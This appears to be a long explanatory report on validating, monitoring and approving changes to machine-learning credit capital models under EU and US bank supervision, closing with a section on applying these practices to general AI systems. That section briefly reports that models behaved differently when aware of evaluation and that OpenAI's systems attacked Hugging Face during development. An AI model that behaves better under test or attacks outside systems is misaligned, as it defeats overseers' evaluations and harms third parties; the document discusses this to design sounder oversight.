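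Validators can find this kind of fault only by going outside the database, for example by checking a sample of loan files against the record. The work is slow and has little to do with machine learning, but inspection results suggest that it deserves priority. Beyer and Kund (2026), in *Severity over quantity*, found that inspectors gave the highest of four severity ratings to 8.4% of the flaws they linked to data-handling rules, compared with 5.7% of other flaws.

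### Scarce skills and a shared employer

Most respondents to the EBA said that validating a machine learning model takes specific skills and technical knowledge. AFME thought that in-house training and moving staff between projects would be enough, but acknowledged that a neural network needs more tests, and more complex ones, than a regression.

In a survey by the consultancy Grant Thornton, banks had between 1 and 50 full-time staff validating their capital models, and between 3 and 75 developing them. The survey found no clear link between staff numbers and bank size. A single validator, however well trained, could hardly repeat all the tests described above on a complex model. A bank can hire outside specialists for some of the work, but it still needs someone who can judge what they deliver.

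Validators also have a conflict of interest, because the bank that pays them would benefit from a lower capital requirement. The ECB says that senior management and the board must receive the validators' conclusions, including any breached thresholds, and that the bank should have a procedure for taking disputes between validators and other units up to board level. Internal audit then reviews the validators' work. These safeguards make it harder for one manager to suppress a criticism, but the conflict remains because auditors and board members belong to the same bank.

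Only the supervisor's inspectors come from outside the bank, and they do not look at every model regularly. In August 2023 the ECB reported that requests from banks had triggered the vast majority of its model investigations over the previous two years. A bank that left a weak model unchanged was therefore less likely to be investigated. In *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025), the ECB announced that it would gradually start more investigations on its own initiative.

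### What inspectors found when they checked the validators

The ECB examined validation at 55 banks as part of its review of internal models, which ended in 2021. It found 45 breaches of existing rules in how banks governed their credit models, and 14 of these concerned validation, more than any other topic. Banks often lacked some of the necessary tests or adequate thresholds, including for back-testing and ranking power. Some banks' validators were not independent enough. The ECB concluded that banks needed to strengthen validation further.

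These results predate the EBA's handbook, and the ECB thought such weaknesses generally affected capital less than the modelling choices did. But a bank with no threshold for back-testing can see its predictions fail year after year without having to act.

Beyer and Kund studied 267 inspections of credit models between 2014 and 2020 after which supervisors made the bank hold more capital until it had repaired the model. The extra capital came to more than €10 billion. The most severe flaws explained the size of these additions, while the number of lesser flaws made no significant difference. Validators therefore do little to protect the bank's capital if they report many minor flaws but miss a serious one.

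Inspections usually follow a bank's request to approve a new or changed model, which its validators should already have examined. The 267 cases suggest that validation often failed to prevent serious problems. But they overlap with the ECB's review, so they don't independently confirm its findings. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they leave out inspections that ended without extra capital and models that validators stopped before the bank applied.

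Other evidence shows that validators do find faults. *Analyzing Credit Risk Model Problems through NLP-Based Clustering and Machine Learning* (Lis, Kubkowski and colleagues, 2023) used 657 criticisms from validation reports on credit risk models. Those criticisms can't include the faults that validators overlooked. Banks' back-testing results are rarely public (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*), so outsiders can't look for the overlooked faults.

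Supervisors could learn more by recording whether a bank's validators had already reported each severe flaw that an inspector finds. If they had, the bank needs to give its validators more influence. If nobody had noticed the flaw, the bank needs better tests or more capable staff.

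## Drift, model updates and which changes need approval first

A model that passes every validation test can still become inaccurate later because the bank's customers or the economy have changed, which modellers call drift. The bank can respond by updating the model, but an update can introduce new errors or lower the bank's capital requirement without good reason. EU law therefore requires banks to get permission for some changes and to notify the supervisor of all others.

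### Two ways for a model to go out of date

A bank's borrowers sometimes change, for example when a bank that mostly lent to restaurants starts lending to builders or accepting companies with more debt. If the model has learned how risky such companies are, it will put more of them in the worse grades and its PDs will still be right. If its training data included very few of them, its ratings are little better than guesses. A model made of decision trees can't distinguish between debt ratios above the highest one it splits on. If that is 0.9, the model treats a ratio of 1.5 exactly like one of 0.95. A logistic regression would keep raising the PD as the ratio rose, though perhaps by the wrong amount.

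In other cases the link between the inputs and default changes. While interest rates are close to zero, a company can carry heavy floating-rate debt for years without trouble. Once rates rise, a company with the same debt and earnings is more likely to default. A model without interest rates as an input gives both companies the same PD, which is too low for the second.

When a bank starts lending to new kinds of borrowers, it can collect more data on them or stop using the model for them until it has enough. More of the old data doesn't help if the relationship between the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts has changed, because that data reflects the old relationship.

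Overfitting can look like drift, because both make a model less accurate on later borrowers than on those it was trained on. Validators can tell the two apart if the developers left some borrowers from the training years out of the training data. A model that does badly on those borrowers too was overfitted from the start. If it does badly only on later borrowers, something has probably changed since the training years.

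### The population stability index

Banks often measure a shift in the borrowers with the population stability index (PSI), which compares how borrowers were spread across the grades when the bank built the model with how they are spread now:

PSI = Σ (A − E) × ln(A / E)

E is the share of borrowers in a grade at development, A is the share now, and the sum runs over all the grades. In an invented example with three grades, the index comes to 0.12:

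| Grade | PD | Share at development (E) | Share now (A) | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| 3 | 4% | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 0.120 |

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 warrants a closer look, and a higher value means a large shift. These limits are conventions with no deeper justification, and they don't account for portfolio size. With ten grades, 1,000 companies at development and 100 now, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.1.

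A bank can calculate the index on the day it rates its borrowers, but it has to wait a year to see who defaults.

But the PSI can't detect a change in the link between inputs and default. If the bank in the table has 10,000 borrowers and each grade still defaults at its assigned rate, the model correctly predicts 155 defaults, so the PDs are still accurate despite the PSI of 0.12. Suppose a second bank also has 10,000 borrowers, still spread 60%, 30% and 10% across the grades, but their default rates have risen to 1%, 2.5% and 5%. Its PSI is zero, but the model predicts 115 defaults and 185 occur.

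Banks can also calculate the index for each input, which helps them find the source of a shift. But these separate indexes miss changes in how inputs combine, which matter more for machine learning. Suppose half of a bank's companies have high debt and half have little cash, and at first only a quarter have both. A few years later, the half with high debt is also the half with little cash. The index for each input is still zero, although the combination has become twice as common. A regression without interaction terms does not use that combination, but a boosted-tree model may depend on it heavily. An index on the final grades would probably register the change.

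A bank needs back-tests by grade as well as a stability index. It can get earlier warning by tracking payments that are 30 days late or checking whether analysts have started overriding the same kind of rating.

### Credit models in the pandemic

The pandemic suddenly changed the link between model inputs and default. British output fell by about a tenth in 2020, yet fewer companies became insolvent than in 2019, because the government guaranteed loans, paid wages and restricted insolvency proceedings. A model that had learned from earlier recessions would have predicted a sharp rise in defaults. Payment holidays also distorted the inputs, because borrowers who had agreed to pause repayments were not recorded as late.

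In a 2020 Bank of England survey, about a third of the banks reported that the pandemic had hurt their machine learning models' performance. The Bank linked this to large movements in economic variables such as unemployment, which meant traditional models needed recalibrating too. The survey relied on banks' own judgement and covered machine learning for many purposes, so it can't show whether the pandemic hurt boosted trees more or less than regressions in setting capital.

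The episode also shows the risk of updating models too quickly. A model retrained on data from 2020 and 2021 would have learned that companies with collapsing sales rarely default, which was true while the support lasted. A bank that started using such a model just as the support ended would have assigned its weakest borrowers PDs that were too low.

### Why capital models should change slowly

Supervisors want a capital model's parameters to stay fairly stable. Some banks wanted lighter treatment for recalibrations, partly because the rules might deter them from using machine learning. In its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), the EBA replied that credit risk, unlike market risk, is not supposed to change frequently, so updates should be rare. A break in economic conditions, the bank's processes or its data might justify one.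 A bank that often updates a machine learning model should analyse the reasons in detail.

The capital rules base a grade's PD on a long-run average, so one bad year moves it only a little. If the average was 1% over ten years and 3% of the grade's companies default in the eleventh, the PD rises to about 1.2%.

The ranking model can undo this stability. A model that relies on recent sales, share prices or account balances will downgrade many companies as soon as a recession starts. Each grade keeps its long-run PD, but the companies move into grades with higher PDs, so the capital requirement rises. If €10 billion of loans all have a PD of 1%, and the LGD and maturity used in the earlier examples, they require €738 million of capital. If the model moves half of them to a grade with a PD of 1.9%, they require €822 million. The bank then needs an extra €84 million of capital just as its losses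 are mounting, and it may respond by lending less, which deepens the recession.

A rating that barely reacts to the economy avoids this, but it is less useful to a loan officer, who wants to know whether a company will survive the coming year. The use test makes the conflict worse, because banks must use the same ratings for lending and capital calculations unless they can justify a difference. Machine learning probably adds to this existing conflict, because developers usually choose the version that best predicts default over the next year, and current conditions help predict it.

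### Models that update themselves

A dynamic model adjusts its own parameters as new data arrive. The ECB allows dynamic machine learning components in capital models, subject to several conditions:

- The bank justifies why the model needs to update itself.
- It monitors the model's performance and how each update affects the outputs. It also assesses whether updates could change the model's logic in unexpected ways, or affect the decisions that rely on it.
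- It prevents the model from automatically putting into effect any change that needs the supervisor's permission or advance notice.
- It watches for a series of small automatic changes that together amount to a material one.

The third condition removes most of the appeal of automatic updating. In practice the model may calculate a new version of itself at any time, but if that version differs enough to need permission or notice, a person has to stop the update and start the formal procedure.

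Banks seem to have little appetite for dynamic models even where they need no such permission. The 13 banks in the ECB's workshops ruled out learning after deployment to keep their models stable and auditable, as Singh and colleagues report. If banks won't let a fraud detector learn by itself, although fraudsters change their methods all the time, the case for a self-learning capital model looks weak. (A challenger model is a better place for it.)

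### The risk that a fixed model goes stale

One objection to freezing a model is that it gets worse every year. A bank that freezes its model in 2026 will rate borrowers in 2030 using relationships estimated from early-2020s data, and the longer it waits to update the model, the bigger and riskier the update becomes.

A bank that keeps its model fixed between updates can still retrain it once a year, have its validators compare the new version with the old one, and only then decide whether to switch. It can also leave the ranking unchanged and update only the PDs attached to the grades.

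Continuous learning would add little to a model of corporate defaults, because defaults arrive slowly. A bank with 10,000 corporate borrowers and an annual default rate of 1% sees about eight new defaults a month. If its model has already learned from 2,000 defaults, a monthly update would mostly reflect noise. The case for continuous learning is stronger for a credit card portfolio with millions of accounts, where thousands of customers default each month and changes in their behaviour show up quickly.

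Banks objected most strongly to the approval process itself. They told the EBA that approval had sometimes taken several years. During that time a bank had to keep using a model it already knew how to improve. The EBA accepted that the volume of applications had caused undue delays and held up improvements. Both European reforms of 2026 were meant to shorten the wait.

### Which changes need permission

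The present rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014). It divides changes to a capital model into three classes:

- A **material change** needs the supervisor's permission before the bank may use it.
- A change with **advance notice** needs no permission, but the bank must report it at least two months beforehand. The supervisor can use that time to object that the change is really material or breaks the rules.
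- A change with **later notice** only has to be reported afterwards.

A change can be material because of its nature or because of its effect on capital. The EBA's draft keeps two thresholds for the effect. A change is material if it lowers the risk-weighted assets covered by the rating system by 15% or more, or the whole group's risk-weighted assets for credit risk by 1.5% or more. A fall of at least 5% in the rating system's risk-weighted assets requires advance notice.

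The two thresholds for a material change are the same amount when a rating system accounts for a tenth of the group's risk-weighted assets. In a group with €200 billion of these assets, the 1.5% group threshold is a fall of €3 billion. A rating system with €10 billion reaches the 15% threshold first, after a fall of €1.5 billion, while one with €60 billion reaches the group threshold first, after a fall of 5%.

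Increases in capital don't count towards either threshold. This makes sense for a rule meant to prevent undercapitalisation, but the size of the change in capital is weak evidence of whether a new model is sound.

Extending a model to new loans works differently, because the main danger is that the model will perform badly on them. Under the draft, an extension needs permission if the risk-weighted assets of the added loans are at least 15% of those the model already covered, or if the extension lowers the group's total risk-weighted assets by 1.5%. Even a smaller extension needs permission unless the bank can prove that the model's data are representative of the new loans. If the bank instead builds a new rating system for those loans, that system needs separate approval, and the rules on changes don't apply.

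### Updates that add up

A bank could easily avoid the thresholds if it were allowed to split a large change into small ones, so the rules require it to combine them. Under the EBA's draft, modifications that a bank makes to a rating system at the same time count as one change, as do modifications of the same nature. If a bank changes how it accounts for recoveries from collateral, first for some types of collateral and then for others, it has to add up the effects.

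The most important rule for a model that updates itself is that the bank has to keep the last approved version and compare every update with it. Suppose a boosted-tree model retrains every quarter and each update lowers risk-weighted assets by 4%. No single update reaches even the 5% threshold for advance notice, but after four updates the total is 0.96⁴, or 84.9%, of its starting level, and that 15.1% fall is material. A bank that compared each version only with the previous one would miss it.

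The draft makes one exception, which lets a bank split a change that takes more than a year to introduce if it follows a phased plan and notifies the supervisor of the plan. The exception is for difficult IT projects, but a supervisor has reason to read such plans closely because each part is then measured against the thresholds separately.

A change that affects several rating systems counts as a separate change for each. A new definition of default could lower the group's total by 1% through one system and by 1% through another, and neither change would reach the 1.5% threshold. The EBA chose this approach partly because it is simpler for banks.

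### The EBA's draft standard of March 2026

EBA (2026) explained that the large number of applications had strained supervisors and delayed repairs. Its draft therefore classifies fewer changes as material by nature and relies more on the thresholds. The table compares the two sets of rules for some changes that matter to machine learning. Any change in the table still needs permission if it reaches a material threshold.

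| Change | Present rules | EBA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a regression with a random forest | Generally permission | Permission |
| Adding a risk driver or changing the weights | Often permission | Advance notice, unless the ranking changes fundamentally |
| Changing how staff override ratings | Permission | Advance notice |
| Dropping a validation test on predictive power | Permission | Advance notice |
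| Adding a stricter validation test | Often permission | Later notice |

The EBA considered relying on the thresholds alone, but estimated that this would cut the number of material changes by about 70%, which it thought went too far. It was particularly concerned about changes to how a model ranks borrowers, because their effect on capital may appear only at a different stage of the business cycle. A new ranking can leave capital unchanged in a good year but make it much lower in a bad year than it would have been under the old ranking.

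The draft therefore treats some changes as material whatever their effect on capital. One is a switch between the EBA's three types of model, which are simple linear models (including simple regressions), simple non-linear models (such as those assembled from components) and more complex models (such as random forests and neural networks). Any such switch needs permission because, in the EBA's view, it can make the model harder to interpret, explain and challenge, or change how far it relies on human judgement.

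This gives banks a clearer test than the ECB's guide, under which a first switch from a "largely traditional" to a "mostly ML-based" design is generally material. It also has some odd effects:

- A bank that replaces a random forest with a neural network stays within the complex type, so this trigger doesn't apply, although the two models work quite differently.
- A bank that gives up its neural network and returns to a regression needs permission, even though the new model is easier to check. Banks that add machine learning as a module they can switch off may find that switching it off is also a material change.
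- An explainable boosting machine is non-linear but people can read its curves. The draft doesn't mention this kind of model, so a bank moving to one from a regression can't be sure which type it belongs to. It would probably need permission in either case.

Retraining a model without changing its type falls under a vaguer rule. The change is material if it fundamentally alters the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across the grades, but each bank defines "fundamentally" for itself. If retraining moves 12% of borrowers to another grade, one bank may need permission while another with a looser limit only has to give notice. Banks have an interest in setting a loose limit. As a partial safeguard, the draft requires each bank to report the effect on the ranking and the grades, and to have its validators or another independent reviewer check how it classified the change.

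Frequent retraining would still be difficult. The draft requires advance notice of changes to the weights of risk drivers and of re-estimations that go beyond adding the latest year's data. Read literally, these rules would force a bank to report each monthly update two months before using it.

The draft becomes law only after the Commission adopts it and the EU publishes it in the Official Journal. According to the Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026), the EBA sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March 2026. In June the ECB's revised guide still cited the 2014 rules. There is no clear record of adoption since then, so a bank planning a change should assume that the 2014 rules still apply.

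### Faster permission from the ECB since October 2026

The EBA's draft would require permission for fewer changes, and the ECB has changed how it gives permission. Until this autumn, a bank that wanted to make a material change generally had to wait for an on-site investigation. In 2025 the ECB carried out 74 investigations of internal models. Requests from banks triggered more than 90% of them, which left at most seven for models that the ECB itself had reason to worry about.

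Since 1 October 2026, a bank may start using a material change shortly after submitting a complete application. The consultancy KPMG says the required confirmation from the bank's internal control function would come from internal audit or the validation unit, and it expects the ECB to want a thorough review before anyone signs.

A temporary floor keeps risk weights at no less than 98% of their current level until the ECB has examined the model on site. When a bank extends a model to new loans, the floor is 100%, so the bank saves no capital until that examination. If the new model raises risk weights, the floor has no effect and the bank holds the additional capital immediately.

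Suppose a bank replaces a regression with boosted trees for a portfolio with €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the new model lowers the figure by 14%. The fall is too small to reach the 15% threshold, but the switch to a complex model makes the change material anyway. Assuming that the floor applies to the portfolio's average risk weight, the minimum capital at 8% is:

| Stage | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital |
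|---|---|---|
| Old model | €10 billion | €800 million |
| New model with the floor | €9.8 billion | €784 million |
| New model after the ECB lifts the floor | €8.6 billion | €688 million |

The bank saves €16 million at once and has to wait for the other €96 million. If shareholders' money costs it five percentage points a year more than borrowing, the wait costs about €4.8 million a year.

The wait could easily last more than half a year. On-site investigations in general took an average of 33 weeks from start to final report in 2025 and 29 weeks in 2026 (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations*, 2026). A bank also has to wait for the investigation to start and for the decision that follows the report. Since material changes no longer trigger an investigation automatically, a model the ECB considers low-risk could remain under the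 floor for a long time.

### Speed against the risk of reversal

The floor limits the harm from a bad model quite well. If the investigators in the example conclude that the portfolio's risk-weighted assets should have been €10.5 billion, the bank should have held €840 million and was €56 million short. With the old model it would have been €40 million short, so using the new model early added only €16 million to the shortfall, the same amount as the initial saving.

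If the new ratings are wrong, the bank will have made bad loans by the time the investigators arrive, and neither this floor nor the output floor prevents that. The ECB's announcement also does not cover a second change made before the first investigation. If each change could lower risk weights by another 2%, five changes would lower them by almost 10% without an inspection. Measuring the floor from the last model the ECB had examined would be simpler and safer.

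The procedure also relies heavily on the bank's own control functions. The ECB thinks these functions have improved since its review of internal models, but a machine learning model is harder for them to assess than a revised regression.

KPMG warns that a later investigation could produce serious findings and even force a bank to reverse the change. Reversal is expensive because the bank has to re-rate every borrower and undo changes in its lending. According to the ECB, one advantage of the reform is that banks no longer need to maintain old and new models side by side while they wait. A careful bank would still keep the old model working until the investigation is over, at least for a change as large as a switch to machine learning.

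On balance, the reform improves the process for most changes. Banks can fix known faults sooner, and the ECB can send its inspectors to the models that worry it most. When a change would lower capital requirements, the floor means a bank has little to gain from rushing out a weak model.

### Whether a first machine learning model can use the faster procedure

The ECB can still make a bank wait for the on-site investigation before using the change in what it calls sensitive cases, a term it has not defined. KPMG concludes that the ECB's supervisory teams will keep some discretion, especially over banks whose control functions have performed poorly. The ECB published its June 2026 guide after announcing the reform, but the guide's machine learning section doesn't say whether a first switch to machine learning is a sensitive case.

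There are good reasons to treat a bank's first use of machine learning as sensitive. The bank's validators are checking such a model for the first time, so the ECB has no track record for judging their confirmation. The ECB already expects machine learning to count towards a model's complexity and materiality. Any fault the validators miss would affect lending from the first day. These reasons are weaker if the machine learning part is a small module that only adjusts a traditional rating.

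A bank planning its first machine learning model should ask its supervisory team early which procedure will apply, and allow time for the slower one.

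## Which of these practices carry over to general AI systems

Capital models do one narrow job, and supervisors built their demands around it. A general AI system, such as a large language model or an agent built on one, performs many tasks that are not fixed in advance. Banks already use language models to search and summarise documents and to draft reports, and AI developers have begun to borrow from bank supervision to oversee these systems. How much they can borrow depends on whether general AI systems share some convenient features of capital models that the banking rules rely on.

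### What made the bank practices workable

A capital model produces one kind of number, such as a probability of default (PD), and the bank uses it for a fixed purpose. Within a year, defaults start to show whether the number was right. A regression can do the same job, so validators have something to compare the model with. If the PD is too low, the bank loses money, which its capital exists to absorb. Inspectors have a legal right to examine the model. The model also behaves the same way when tested, since a boosted-tree model gives a company the same PD whether a loan officer or a validator runs it.

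Approved bank models still failed under these conditions, but supervisors and researchers could find the failures and measure them.

How far these practices carry over to general AI depends largely on whether approval covers one use of a model or the model itself. A bank may want a language model only to sort customer complaints, while the developer releases the same model to millions of people who use it for whatever they like.

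| Condition | General AI system doing one set task in a bank | General AI system as its developer releases it |
|---|---|---|
| One numerical output | Sometimes, if it sorts or scores | No, it produces text and actions |
| Fixed purpose | Yes, if the bank enforces it | No |
| Outcomes that later reveal errors | Often, though people have to judge many of them | For common errors, but a disaster may be the first sign of a rare one |
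| Simple model to compare with | Often | No |
| Losses that capital can absorb | Usually | Not for deaths or widespread damage |
| Legal access for inspectors | To the bank, less surely to its supplier | Outside evaluators mostly depend on the developer's consent |
| No reaction to tests | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Capital rules also ensure that rejecting a model causes fairly little disruption. The bank can keep its old model or move to the standardised approach, and it can go on lending either way. Language models have no standardised approach, and the nearest equivalents are the previous version of the system or a person doing the work.

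### How bank supervisors treat language models and agents

SR 26-2, the American guidance of April 2026, excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say they expect each bank to use its own risk management to determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announced that the agencies planned to ask "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds. The exclusion was still in effect in November.

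American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these systems out of the guidance because the technology moves too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still need controls. That is a fair reading of the footnote, but it is odd that the guidance gives several pages to testing and monitoring a bank's credit regression and one footnote to an agent that can move customers' money.

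The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in November 2025, when it consulted on AI risk guidelines for financial institutions that also cover generative AI and agents.

The fullest discussion from the supervisors' side is *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors. It reviews guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Few mention explainability, but many of their provisions implicitly require it. For example, a validator can't judge whether a model is conceptually sound without some idea of how it reaches its results.

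Language models fit these provisions badly. They choose each word partly by a random draw among likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Outsiders often don't know what data the developer trained the model on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that when rules adjust to risk, a model that nobody can explain gets a higher risk rating. The higher rating brings stricter demands for explanation, so the strictest demands apply to the models least able to meet them.

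Most banks can't afford to build a language model, so they have to buy access to one. Guidelines differ on what a bank should do if its supplier won't reveal how a model works. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must not treat a supplier's model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Japan lets validators work from the best information available. Read strictly, the UAE rule would keep commercial language models out of any important task, while Japan's would allow them on weaker evidence than a bank needs for a regression model it built itself.

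Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could let a bank use a complex model that falls slightly short on explainability if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results, human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop it in extreme situations. For regulatory capital, supervisors could restrict such models to certain exposures or apply a stricter output floor to their risk weights. Applying a floor to each such model would also catch one that badly underestimates risk, even if cautious models elsewhere in the bank would offset the error in the total.

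This compromise suits boosted trees much better than language models, because it applies only where the gap in explainability is small and requires proof of better performance. Such proof is hard to give without right answers to test against, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by the Singapore authority that some uses of generative AI have none readily available. They conclude that the lack of explainability may confine language models to low-risk activities.

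### A stated purpose and enforced limits

Under SR 26-2, sound model development begins with a clear statement of purpose. A bank that extends a model to a new use should analyse that use separately. A general AI system has no single purpose, but a bank can approve one use of it at a time. The bank might allow a language model to summarise loan files for analysts, but not to rate borrowers or write to customers.

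A written limit is enough for a PD regression, which can only output a probability of default. A general AI system can often do things outside its stated purpose, so the bank has to limit what the system can reach. In the example, the bank would give the model read-only access to the loan files and no access to email or the rating system. Validators can then test the limit by instructing the model to change a rating and checking that the attempt fails.

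This doesn't help much with the developer's own approval, because the developer can't list every use and the worst risks may come from abilities nobody asked for. A developer could still state which uses it has tested and which it forbids, and tell customers to treat everything else as untested. That would help a careful bank, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from misusing the system.

### Independent validation

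Banks separate the people who build a model from those who test it and those who audit both groups' work. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed a similar structure for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams are the first line and manage risks in their daily work. Risk and compliance staff are the second and support and challenge those teams. Internal auditors are the third and give the board an independent view. Schuett argued that this structure could expose gaps in a company's risk coverage and help the board oversee management.

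The three lines of defence are the easiest bank practice to copy because they depend on how a company organises its staff, not on how its models work. But the ECB found missing tests and insufficiently independent validators at banks that already had this structure. An AI company could set up all three lines and still have nobody who can tell whether a system is safe.

Testing is harder to carry over to general AI systems. A validator who back-tests a grade of 1,000 companies with a 1% probability of default expects about ten defaults, which is enough to reveal a large error. Serious failures of a general AI system should be far rarer, so even a long run of clean tests proves little. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure, the validator can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.03%. At a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean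 300 serious failures a day. The validator would need about three million clean tests to rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence.

Someone also has to decide whether each task went well. At five minutes each, checking 10,000 tasks takes more than 800 hours, or about five months of one person's work. Other AI systems can do much of the checking, but someone then has to validate those systems too.

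Large companies rarely default, so banks have few defaults of their own to study and add data from outside the bank. AI developers have a similar problem and could pool their records of serious incidents and near misses. Validators could also use these records to decide which failures to look for.

These calculations assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. But Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that, in its work with OpenAI, models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. A system may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test, and more tests of the same kind would repeat the error. Validators therefore need to review real work, for example a random sample of the actions an agent took for staff or customers. They can also hide test tasks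 among ordinary ones, though the system may learn to detect those too.

Validation also has to start earlier. A bank can validate a capital model before first use because an unfinished PD model on a developer's computer harms nobody, but an agent can do damage during training or while the developer's own staff use it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the final version could not have caught that problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors every place where it runs.

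OpenAI now lets outside assessors work inside the company, and their first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is closer to what a general AI system needs than a single test at the end, provided that the company holds a model back when the assessors find a serious problem.

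One of OpenAI's outside projects closely resembles an inspection of a bank's validators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work in which the research organisation will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It would also be useful to give OpenAI's testers some models with planted faults and count how many of the faults they find.

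### Challengers without a simple model

For a fixed task, a bank can often build a simple challenger model. For example, if a language model sorts complaints into ten categories, a regression on the words in each complaint can do the same. People can then label a random sample of the complaints on which the two models disagree. If the regression is right as often as the language model in that sample, the bank has no reason to use the language model for that task.

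A simple model can't serve as the challenger to a general AI system, because no simple model can write software, negotiate and summarise a contract. The obvious alternative is another general AI system, but the two may make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on much of the same text. Suppose each of two systems makes a serious error in 2% of loan summaries. If the errors are independent, both systems will get about four summaries in 10,000 wrong. If half of one system's errors also occur in the other, both will get about 100 in 10,000 wrong. A bank that checked only the summaries on which the systems disagreed could miss most of those 100.

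People make a better challenger for such work, though an expensive one. An analyst could summarise 200 randomly chosen files without seeing the system's summaries, and a colleague could then compare the two sets. The comparison also gives the bank an error rate for the analyst, which matters because the system only has to be better than the realistic alternative.

### Explanations for different readers

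Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend matching explanations to their audience, since a rejected customer wants to know what would have changed the decision, while validators and supervisors need to know how the model behaves in general. This principle carries over to general AI systems, but most of the explanation tools don't. SHAP, for example, divides a numerical output such as a probability of default among a list of inputs, so it does not directly apply to a four-page summary of a loan file.

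A language model can also explain its own answer, but the explanation is unreliable, even if it is easy to read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that it may not describe how the model reached its conclusion. They mention research at Anthropic that traces intermediate steps between a prompt and an answer inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. This tracing is better evidence than the model's own explanation, but it covers only one answer at a time and leaves parts of the process unexplained.

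A bank can still test a written explanation. In a hypothetical case, an assistant recommends downgrading a company "because sales are falling". The validator runs the assistant 100 times on the original file and 100 times on a copy with stable sales. It recommends a downgrade 80 times with falling sales and 76 times with stable sales, a difference that chance could easily produce. Falling sales are probably not the main reason for the recommendation. The validator should next change other facts in the file, one at a time and then in pairs.

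A record of what an agent did is often more useful than its stated reasons, because an inspector can check which files it opened, which commands it ran and what it changed without relying on the agent's own account. A loan officer reading a summary needs links to the passages it is based on. Board members need to know the system's error rate, the limits on it and the incidents so far, all of which they can discuss without understanding neural networks.

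### Controlling changes when there is no capital figure

EU law measures a change to a capital model partly by its effect on risk-weighted assets. A general AI system has no equivalent figure, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. A supplier may retrain the system, or a bank may alter its instructions or connect it to a new database. Giving an agent permission to send payments changes none of its parameters but may matter more than retraining it.

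A workable version would combine the two triggers in the EU rules. Some changes, such as a new underlying model, a new tool, or access to new data, would need approval because of their nature. For other changes, the bank would run a fixed set of tests and compare the results with those of the last approved version.

That comparison matters because suppliers update their systems often. Suppose the approved version handles 970 of 1,000 test cases correctly, and three successive updates reduce this to 962, 955 and 949. No single update loses more than eight cases, which could easily be chance, but the total loss of 21 is much less likely to be chance.

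The bank has to keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly, because a supplier could otherwise train the system on them. It should also look at individual failures, since a version with a higher overall score may have lost an important safeguard. Its contract needs to guarantee access to the approved version until the bank has tested the next one, so that the supplier doesn't decide when the bank changes its model.

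### Conservative limits until someone has inspected the system

The ECB's temporary floor lets a bank start using a changed model, but the bank gives up most of the capital saving until an inspection. A bank can similarly limit a general AI system's number of users, available tools and transaction sizes. SR 26-2 already treats limits on use as a control for the models it covers.

Such limits work well when the possible loss has a maximum. An agent that can make 200 payments a day of up to €500 each can lose at most €100,000 a day. If the bank needs three days to notice a fault, it can lose at most €300,000, and it can decide in advance whether that is acceptable. Requiring a person to approve each payment lowers the risk further, but only if that person has time to read each one.

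Other harm can't be capped this way. If an agent publishes confidential customer data, stopping it an hour later doesn't make the data secret again. A circuit breaker helps only if the bank notices the harm while it is still small. The problem is worse for developers, because a system that helps someone make a weapon may cause deaths that no amount of capital can compensate for. Developers need to test for such abilities before release. A developer that can't show adequate protection should withhold the system or remove the ability, because releasing it under a modest limit wouldn't protect people as well as the ECB's floor protects banks.

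The floor also reduces what a bank gains by rushing, and AI developers could use that idea. If a company could sell a new system to only a few customers until outsiders had examined it, the company would gain less from launching early.

### Resident examiners and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the pledge. Amodei wrote that the idea "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In October, Anthropic again likened the evaluators to resident bank examiners.

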